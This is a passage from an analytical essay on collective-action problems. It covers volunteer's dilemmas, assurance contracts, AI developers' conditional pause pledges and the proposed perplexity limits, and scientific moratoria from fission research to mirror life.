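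Alternatively, a coordinator can choose one of those who offer, as the neighbour who went door to door did. If the players are identical, this amounts to drawing lots among the yielders, so a street of ten stays dark 5.7% of the time. As with shared costs, larger groups are more likely to produce no offers. Bergstrom and Leo (2015) also proved this in *Co-ordinated Volunteers' Dilemmas*. A lottery among all ten would be better if everyone would obey it. Asking for offers is more useful when some players would refuse.

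The experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues used a rule of this kind. Everyone in a group except one unlucky member received $10. Within 30 seconds, any of the others could offer to give up $1 or $4, and the unlucky member would then receive $10 minus that amount. Only the first person to offer paid, and a random draw settled ties. When helping cost $4, about 40% of people made no offer if they were the only possible helper, and about 60% made none if there were three or more. If people decided independently, three possible helpers would all stay silent 22% of the time, and seven would less than 3% of the time. Individuals offered less often in larger groups, but the person in need was more likely to get help.

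These offers were binding, and they might have meant less if they had not been. When helping cost $4 and the group would learn who had paid, about half of the people who offered at the first possible moment said afterwards that they would rather somebody else paid. Bergstrom and colleagues also show that if people like having offered, everyone in a large group may offer because each is unlikely to be chosen, even though none of them would help alone. A coordinator who counts such offers but cannot enforce them may greatly overestimate how many people will act.

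### Committing to hold out

A player can also settle who yields by making himself unable to. A household could have its telephone cut off and show its neighbour the dead line, and the neighbour would then have to call.

Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward's *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods* (1982) analyses games in which many players can commit themselves not to yield. If k of n players must yield, n − k can safely hold out. Whoever commits first can be among those who hold out and leave the yielding to others, so everyone has a reason to hurry. But players who hurry may commit before they can see who else has, and if more than n − k commit, too few are left to yield and disaster is certain.

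Suppose a street has two households, and each decides whether to cut its line without seeing what the other does. A household that keeps its line expects 4 whatever its neighbour does. A household that cuts its line gets 5 if the neighbour keeps theirs and 0 if both are cut. The race to commit is therefore another volunteer's dilemma, in which keeping the line counts as yielding. In the mixed equilibrium, each household cuts its line 20% of the time. Both lines are cut 4% of the time, and when both still work, both households may still fail to call. The total risk of a dark street is 6.6%, compared with 4% if neither could commit. Each household still expects 4, so it gains nothing from being able to commit. With ten households, the increase in risk is smaller, from about 17% to 18%.

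When several players must yield, fewer can safely commit to not yielding. On a street of five households where three must call, at most two can safely cut their phone lines. If each household independently cuts its line 40% of the time, two lines are cut on average, but 32% of the time three or more are cut, leaving too few households able to call.

Commitments do less harm if they become visible one at a time. Households can then see when no safe places are left, and those that have not yet committed know that they must yield. Real players may also be slower to commit than theory suggests. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) found that people used advance commitments less than theory predicted, although they studied two-party bargaining, not chicken.

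Ward showed in 1987 that a reputation for holding out can backfire when there are more than two players. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are the three households on a street that needs two calls. Bob should call only if there is at least a one-in-five chance that exactly one of the others will. If he thinks Carol is 90% likely to call, learning that Ann never will gives him a strong reason to call. If he thinks Carol is only 10% likely to call, the same news makes him give up, because he would probably be calling alone. Ann's refusal makes Bob more willing to call only if he thinks Carol probably will. Ward warned that players who carry over the lesson of two-player chicken could make a group less likely to provide vital goods such as security or a stable environment.

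### Lists, signals and willing players

Every method of choosing who yields needs an agreed list of players. If two of the ten names in the hat belong to empty houses, the street stays dark one time in five, which is worse than having no lottery. Larger groups have more arrivals and departures to track. An unlisted household does no harm when one call is enough, but it can when the group can tolerate only a few holdouts. For example, if a shared tank can support only one garden during a drought, a newcomer who waters a second can empty it.

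The named player must also notice the signal and act on it. The others do best to stay silent as long as he is at least 80% likely to call. If he is only 85% reliable, nobody calls and the street stays dark 15% of the time, so the lottery helps very little.

More players also make it harder to be sure that everyone is following the same signal. If each household is 95% likely to have heard about the draw, the chance that all of them have heard is 60% on a street of ten and 8% on a street of fifty. Those who have not heard may call anyway, which gives the named household a reason to stay silent. If each of the others has a 5% chance of calling uninvited, the named household's call is needed 63% of the time on a street of ten but only 8% of the time on a street of fifty, where it does better to stay silent.

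Finally, the named player must find yielding better than the bad outcome. A household with its own generator gains little from making the call. If one household in ten has a generator, the lottery fails one time in ten. The organiser could leave those households out, but others would then have a reason to claim that they had a generator. Such claims are harder to check in a large group, where people know less about one another.

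### Naming several players

If three households must call, the lottery has to name three, because a household named alone would lose 1 by calling and achieve nothing. Alphons van de Kragt, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes (1983) called a group that is just large enough a "minimal contributing set". If the others in the group obey, their calls still fail without the last member's, so no member can leave the work to the rest. On a street of ten, each household's expected payoff is then 4.7, compared with 3.48 in the better mixed equilibrium, and the probability of failure falls from 23% to zero.

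This works only if the three trust one another, because naming them turns a many-player game of chicken into a stag hunt among them, in which a single refusal makes the effort fail. The table shows how much trust this takes when r = 0.2.

| Number who must yield | Chance that all obey, if each is 95% reliable | Confidence each needs in every other named player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | None |
| 3 | 86% | 45% |
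| 5 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 60% | 84% |

Naming one more household than needed can make the group less likely to fail. If three households must call and the lottery names exactly three, each 95% reliable, the group fails 14% of the time. If the lottery names a fourth, each has some reason to leave the work to the other three and calls only 92% of the time, but the group fails about 3% of the time.

If a group can tolerate only a fixed number of holdouts, the number of players who must yield grows with the group. When a shared tank can support only one garden, a lottery can choose which household may water, but every other household must then refrain. If each of them independently refrains 95% of the time, they all refrain 63% of the time on a street of ten households and 8% of the time on a street of fifty. A pledge that takes effect only if enough others also make it could ease players' doubts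 about one another before anyone gives anything up.

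## Conditional pledges and minimum-participation clauses

When all ten households on a street must give up their gardens to save a shared tank, each needs to be about 84% confident that each of the others will do so if r = 0.2. Suppose a neighbour circulates a pledge to stop watering that binds only if all ten sign. A household that signs loses nothing if another refuses, so it no longer needs 84% confidence. Any chance that the other nine will sign is enough reason to sign.

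In economics, an assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others also pledge. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. A treaty's minimum-participation clause sets how many parties, or which ones, must join before the treaty takes effect.

Let m be the number of signatures that the contract requires. Suppose that the bad outcome is averted if m players yield, and that nobody yields without the contract. If exactly m − 1 others sign, a player's signature brings the contract into force and he gains b − c. If m or more others sign, he would have got b anyway, so he loses c by signing. If fewer than m − 1 others sign, his signature makes no difference. When m = n, the other n − 1 players can never reach m without him, so signing cannot hurt him.

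But a household that expects several refusals gains nothing by signing, so universal refusal is still an equilibrium. Even a small inconvenience can then deter households from signing. With b = 5 and c = 1, each household gains 4 if all ten sign. If signing takes an evening of argument that lowers its payoff by 0.04, a hundredth of that gain, a household should sign only if it is at least 60% confident that each of the others will.

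### Paying people who sign

Alexander Tabarrok removed this weakness in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). In his scheme, if too few people sign, the organiser pays those who did. When the contract requires everybody, a household that signs gets either 4 or the payment, while one that refuses gets nothing, because its refusal cancels the contract. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do (the meaning of "dominant" here), so everyone signs and the organiser never has to pay.

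The payment has less effect when the contract requires only some of the players. The table shows the street of five households where three must call, with b = 5 and c = 1. The contract figures, like others in this section without a named source, come from solving the equilibrium condition numerically.

| Arrangement | Is universal refusal an equilibrium? | Each signs or calls, best symmetric equilibrium | Failure |
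|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Yes | 76.0% | 9.4% |
| Contract for three signatures | Yes | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| The same, with 1 paid to each signer if it fails | No | 77.3% | 8.1% |
| Contract for all five signatures | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The payment rules out the worst equilibrium but, like a simple refund, barely changes the best one, because players can still hope to free-ride.

Experiments support this distinction between the fear of yielding in vain and the hope of a free ride. Robyn Dawes, John Orbell and colleagues tested a remedy for each in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986). In one group, contributors got their money back if too few people contributed. In another, everybody had to contribute if enough people volunteered, so nobody could profit by staying out. The second rule raised contributions much more than the money-back guarantee did.

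Payments to signers can nevertheless help when people choose how much to give and when. In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that bonuses could raise the success rate of laboratory fundraising campaigns by half or more. Paying only the early contributors worked as well as paying all of them, and cost less. This is encouraging for small public projects, but the scheme needs an organiser who can afford to pay if the campaign fails. Using it with companies that have a great deal at stake would require somebody to make them a credible offer of payment.

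### How many signatures to require

Suppose a street of ten households needs only three to yield, but the organiser may ask for more than three signatures. The last column of the table allows for households that will never sign, perhaps because they have their own well. Each household has a 5% chance of being one of these, and the others know the odds.

| Signatures required | Each signs, if all are willing | Contract fails, if all are willing | Contract fails, if 5% never sign |
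|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 59% | 18% | 18% |
| 8 | 89% | 8% | 8% |
| 9 | 97% | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

If the contract needs only three of the ten households to sign, each would rather be one of the seven that don't, so they are again playing chicken, this time over who signs. If it needs all ten, no household can stay out of a contract that takes effect, but any one of them can block it by refusing to sign. In this example, the organiser does best to ask for eight or nine signatures.

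Requiring more signatures than are needed to avert the danger wastes effort, but it can still leave the players better off. If all households are willing, the average payoff per household is 4 when the contract requires ten signatures and 3.65 when it requires three. The lottery that names three households would be better than either, with an average payoff of 4.7.

In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice asked why governments agree to minimum-participation clauses. In their model, countries first choose the minimum number of members, then decide whether to join, and finally set their policies. A member of a treaty without a clause can leave and still enjoy most of what the remaining members provide, but if a treaty has only just enough members to satisfy its clause, any departure would end it.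 Carraro and colleagues found that a treaty covering only some countries can form this way, and that even countries that don't intend to sign may support the clause because they benefit from the signatories' restraint.

People may tolerate free riders less than the countries in this model do. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let the members of a group set up a body to enforce contributions. Participants were often unwilling to set it up if some members would stay outside it, even when those inside would have gained. A clause that requires fewer than all n players to join may therefore fail because people consider it unfair.

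### Vetoes in real treaties

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, decided in 2001 not to join. The treaty then could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. This effective veto gave supporters of the treaty a reason to offer Russia concessions. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

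The Paris Agreement of 2015 could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. No single country produced enough to block it, and it took effect in less than a year. However, countries choose their own emission targets under the agreement, so joining commits them to much less than a treaty with fixed cuts would. The agreement's quick start is therefore weak evidence that countries will accept costly restraint.

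The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a far stricter rule. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated. More than 170 states have ratified it, but the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have only signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The rule protects each nuclear power from having to give up tests while a rival can still test, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty.

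A clause should name its members if a single outside country or company could cause the whole harm, because a contract without that party may be worthless. If an outsider would only reduce the benefit, naming members does more damage than the outsider would, because it gives each named member a veto. Negotiators can also make it less attractive to stay outside. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, from countries together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls, but it restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members.

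The parties to a contract must also keep to it after everybody has signed. If saving water works only when every household does it, no household has a reason to cheat as long as the others keep their word. Competitors in a prisoner's dilemma do have a reason to cheat. An assurance contract can persuade them to sign, because each prefers joint restraint to none, but somebody has to detect and punish breaches.

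### What AI developers have promised

Several statements by AI developers resemble assurance contracts. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and assist it under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), which sets out the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes promises that depend on its competitors. Anthropic added a statement about joint slowdowns in *When AI Builds Itself* (dated 4 June 2026 in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on development.

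| Pledge or proposal | Trigger | Who must join | Who verifies | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first | Nobody else | Nobody named | OpenAI settles the details case by case |
| Anthropic, February 2026, when ahead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Nobody else | Anthropic, using its own judgement | The promise to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
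| Anthropic, February 2026, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk | All those competitors | Anthropic, using its own judgement | No promise to delay if one competitor falls short |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Systems for checking a slowdown exist, and other frontier developers verifiably slow or pause | Several well-resourced developers in several countries | Systems that nobody has yet built | Anthropic "expects" to slow down and does not commit to it |
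| Pachocki, November 2026 | Models reach an agreed limit, with no figure yet | Developers across the industry | Nobody named | Developers may pass the limit once they reach a safety milestone, also not yet agreed |

OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under its Charter, a typical trigger for stepping aside was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise depended on who was ahead, not on how many others yielded. If every developer had made and kept this promise, the leader would have carried on and the rest would have helped, much as a group of unequal players can leave a task to the strongest. But each developer would have had to accept that a rival was both ahead and "value-aligned", and each had an interest in concluding otherwise. Euronews (2026) reported in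 April that OpenAI's latest principles had dropped the promise, though it was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In its February policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. In the terms used here, Anthropic believed it might yield in vain. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

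Anthropic's competitor-related commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The commitments cover two situations. In the first, Anthropic is well ahead and can delay without much weakening its position. In the second, all its relevant competitors are careful, so a delay would not hand the lead to a reckless one. Anthropic does not promise to delay when it has no large lead and at least one strong competitor is careless, although that is when chicken is most dangerous. It does promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safety measure if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

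Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It will commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

Anthropic's old unconditional promise gave it a reason not to conclude that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. That conclusion would have triggered expensive precautions or even a pause. A conditional pledge has the same problem if its trigger depends on the developer's own judgement, because a developer that wants to carry on can doubt that its rivals are careful, or that it still has a significant lead.

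The June statement has a gap that an ordinary assurance contract does not. Suppose five developers each promise to slow down if the others verifiably do so. They all keep their promises if all five slow down, but also if none does, because then nobody's condition has been met. Each developer can therefore wait to see the others slow down first. In an assurance contract, a signature counts towards the required number before anyone has yielded, and all the obligations start together once that number is reached.

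Anthropic notes that a credible pause needs a rule for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It also leaves open how many "other developers at or near the frontier" must join. The blog Tech Trenches read the statement as requiring every rival, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That goes too far if a few major developers would be enough. But until Anthropic specifies the number, it can choose one later, when it knows who has refused.

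### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed filling the first of these gaps with a number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, and lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. In natural logarithms, a score of 0.8 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 45%, and 0.7 means about 50%.

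OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had set neither a limit nor a date.

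An agreed limit would give developers a definite point at which to stop, and the collective-risk experiments suggest that people restrain themselves much more readily when they know the threshold. But the point at which the danger begins would remain unknown, so a developer who thought the limit too cautious would still have a reason to cross it.

On the day of the proposal, David Manheim raised a different problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He explains that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict and so lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and another splits it into 1,600, and both predict the whole passage equally well, with a total score of 1,040. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.80 for the first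 and 0.65 for the second. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second developer but not the first, even though their models are equally good at prediction.

OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this would not be hard. They were right that the adjustment is easy, since dividing the total by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft had published a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, but it was directly comparable only because Microsoft used OpenAI's way of dividing text and had OpenAI's permission to use its test set. Manheim replied that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave rivals to explain why the rule needs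 adjusting before it is fair.

Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which other developers cannot normally use. Any developer could use a public test, but some might train on it, by accident or on purpose.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes models capable. It measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman added that a developer could deliberately worsen its score with little loss of useful ability, and that research would continue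 to advance while training stood still. He would rather limit computing power. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a fuller scheme in *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Under their plan, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. They all resume only after somebody has analysed the danger and they have met agreed safety thresholds.

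This solves the problem of who moves first, because one failed test starts the pause for everybody. It should also make developers more willing to report a failure, since their rivals would have to stop too. But a developer that is behind might welcome a pause that lets it catch up, and the leader might suspect it of exaggerating a bad result. Much depends on what counts as failing and which models are "similar", and Alaga and Schuett leave both open.

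They describe four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or obey a law. A shared auditor looks better than the pledges in the table in one important way, because someone other than the developers would decide whether the trigger had occurred. The voluntary version has no enforcement unless developers agree to it.

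Models of AI races suggest that enforcement matters a good deal. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and Francisco Santos, 2022) models a race in which developers can move faster by neglecting safety. Punishing every developer who took risks could make society worse off, because some risks were worth taking. Letting developers choose whether to make a safety commitment, and punishing only those who broke it, led to good outcomes in all the short races studied. None of the pledges in the table has a penalty for breaking it, so this result does not support them as they stand.

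In a 2017 model, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts found that groups should require more members to commit when cooperation is harder and agreements cost more to arrange. In *Both Eyes Open* (2024), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han consider who would detect a breach, and show that paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire. If companies learn to behave well when an audit is thorough, good auditors find little, earn little and have no reason to improve their methods. Bova and his colleagues recommend paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. These evolutionary models are a poor fit for a small number of large companies, but they can still expose bad incentives.

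### Antitrust limits

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to stop work together, and Alaga and Schuett name this risk as a particular obstacle to their scheme. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pause delays products that would otherwise compete for customers. A good motive may not be a defence, as *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows. A professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court held that this danger could not justify suppressing competition.

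A public conditional promise can also cause legal trouble even if the companies involved never reach an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors that the company would stop cutting prices if its main rival did the same. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. Its complaint was about prices, and a court might be more lenient toward a safety pause, but a lawyer could still advise a developer to keep its conditions vague. An assurance contract loses most of its benefit if it is vague about who must do what.

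Developers have some safer options. Each can decide on its own to pause, and they can lobby together for a law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that having a third party pass on news of a failed test might avoid some of the difficulty. A legal duty would avoid more of it, because each company would be obeying the government, not an agreement with its rivals. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to impose a waiting period, which would work this way. It would also stop the companies covered by the law from competing to stay outside. A developer beyond the law's reach could still hold out, and governments would then have to decide how many countries must join before any of them is bound.

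## Scientific moratoria and the single defector

Scientists have tried several times to stop research that any capable laboratory could continue, which meant that a single holdout could defeat everyone else's restraint. Here, yielding means not doing the research, and every player must yield for the moratorium to work (k = n).

If each of n actors yields independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them yield is 0.95^n.

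| Actors | All yield, if each is 95% reliable | All yield, if each is 99% reliable | Reliability each needs for a 95% chance that all yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.7% |

A longer moratorium, like a larger group, makes it more likely that someone will defect. If five laboratories each have a 99% chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that all five do so for ten years is about 60%.

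When every player must yield, adding players makes failure more likely, even if each newcomer is as willing to yield as the existing players. The volunteer's dilemma also gets worse as the number of players grows, but only because each player is less likely to yield when someone else could do it instead.

The figures in the table assume that the actors decide independently. But a war can push many laboratories to proceed at once, and a shared norm can hold many back. If all the actors always made the same choice, their number would not matter.

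Even if the actors trust one another, one of them may proceed because he would gain more than he would lose, or because he thinks the danger is small.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor who underestimates the danger can do harm despite good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups in which everybody wants what is best for the world and any one member can act alone. In such a group, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone whether to act.

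Suppose five laboratories could each release a genetically modified mosquito, and the release would do harm worth −1 on some scale. Each laboratory makes its own estimate, which is right on average but has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory will wrongly estimate the value to be positive 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

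1 − 0.84^5 = 58%.

With ten laboratories it is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%. None of them is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and suggest several ways to do so. The table uses their model to apply these methods to the five laboratories, and adds a rule that everybody must agree.

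| Rule | A harmful release (−1) goes ahead | A beneficial release (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may act on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any laboratory may act if its estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| One laboratory, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The laboratories average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

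The second rule needs no communication. A laboratory's decision matters only if the other four have decided against the release, so it should estimate how good the release is likely to be, assuming the others all think it a bad idea. The cutoff of 1.13 is best if the true values of possible releases are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* develops this argument and shows that sufficiently rational people would hold back without consulting anyone. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculation and suggest voting or deferring to existing institutions instead.

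The last row shows the danger of waiting for consensus. A single pessimist can block the release, so five laboratories that must all agree will reject a beneficial release 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

A broader objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Hornbein (2020) argues in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* that such acts have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, but reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

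The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity, but much weaker when a mistake would be irreversible and affect everybody, because the gains from past acts of defiance provide little evidence about that risk. The principle also cannot restrain someone who proceeds for profit or fame, since it is meant to make people who care about the common good more cautious.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

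In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on uranium fission from helping Nazi Germany build a bomb. A bomb would need a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard nearly stopped publication of the key measurements.

Only two groups were then doing the decisive experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, first answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" He later agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Szilard and his friends also won over a laboratory in Washington, leading British physicists and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. Joliot's team refused. In April it published an estimate that each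 fission released between three and four neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

Joliot's team had several reasons for refusing. It doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which is the problem in a stag hunt. Reassurance would have addressed this doubt but not the team's other reasons. The team feared losing credit, and with it the money for work on nuclear power, so it had something to gain by refusing. It also thought a bomb was many years away, if possible at all, so it saw less danger than Szilard did.

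Weart thinks the scheme nearly succeeded, but French agreement might have achieved only a delay. According to Badash (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, it was already widely known that such a bomb had come closer.

A second attempt worked. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of scientists read papers on fission before publication. The committee would hold back sensitive papers and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that the authors kept the credit. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

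Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to keep secret his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

By 1940 the war had made the danger obvious, and scientists in France and Britain had already stopped publishing. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, since physicists could not easily publish without them. Relying on editors greatly reduces the number of people who must all yield.

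### Two pauses that held

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Several committee members were doing such work themselves. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed that research could continue under strict guidelines. Those guidelines influenced the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

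In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose teams had already produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, both signed the announcement. The pause lasted about a year, but journals published both teams' results during that time, so it delayed further experiments without keeping the first results secret.

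American policy later became much stricter. In July the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for research likely to make pathogens more dangerous in any of seven ways. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

### He Jiankui

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but nobody had stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

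Nearly every scientist able to do this had held back, but one was enough to break the norm. The norm partly recovered: scientists condemned the experiment, China tightened its laws, and nobody else announced such a birth in the years immediately after his conviction. A moratorium can survive a breach if the harm stays limited, but if the first breach releases something that spreads by itself, punishing the person responsible comes too late to prevent the harm.

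### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They might evade immune systems and natural predators, and so spread unchecked. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. "Everyone needs to agree on how to proceed," the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the accompanying technical report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025).

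Some signatories of the warning were giving up their own plans. Adamala and Glass explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018 and now want such work to stop unless compelling evidence shows that it is safe. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the warning's co-authors do not believe that anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

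Institutions have begun to support the scientists' restraint. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, ruled out paying for such work. The American policy of July 2026 also bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Reviewers may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not of a dangerous kind. Researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

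Stopping privately funded work in the United States would take a new law. No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the American policy.

Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to not creating mirror life even if it suspects others of trying. This commitment would be unconditional, unlike the pledges that AI developers have made. It makes sense if the danger is as great as Kalra and colleagues fear, because a country would gain no protection by making its own mirror organism.

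Holding back from making mirror life has been fairly easy so far, because nobody can make it yet. In 2024 the scientists estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Restraint will be harder if mirror life becomes feasible, and BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop it is growing.

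### The AI letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments would impose it if developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

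No leading developer announced such a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but a developer with no such training run under way gives up nothing by not starting one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

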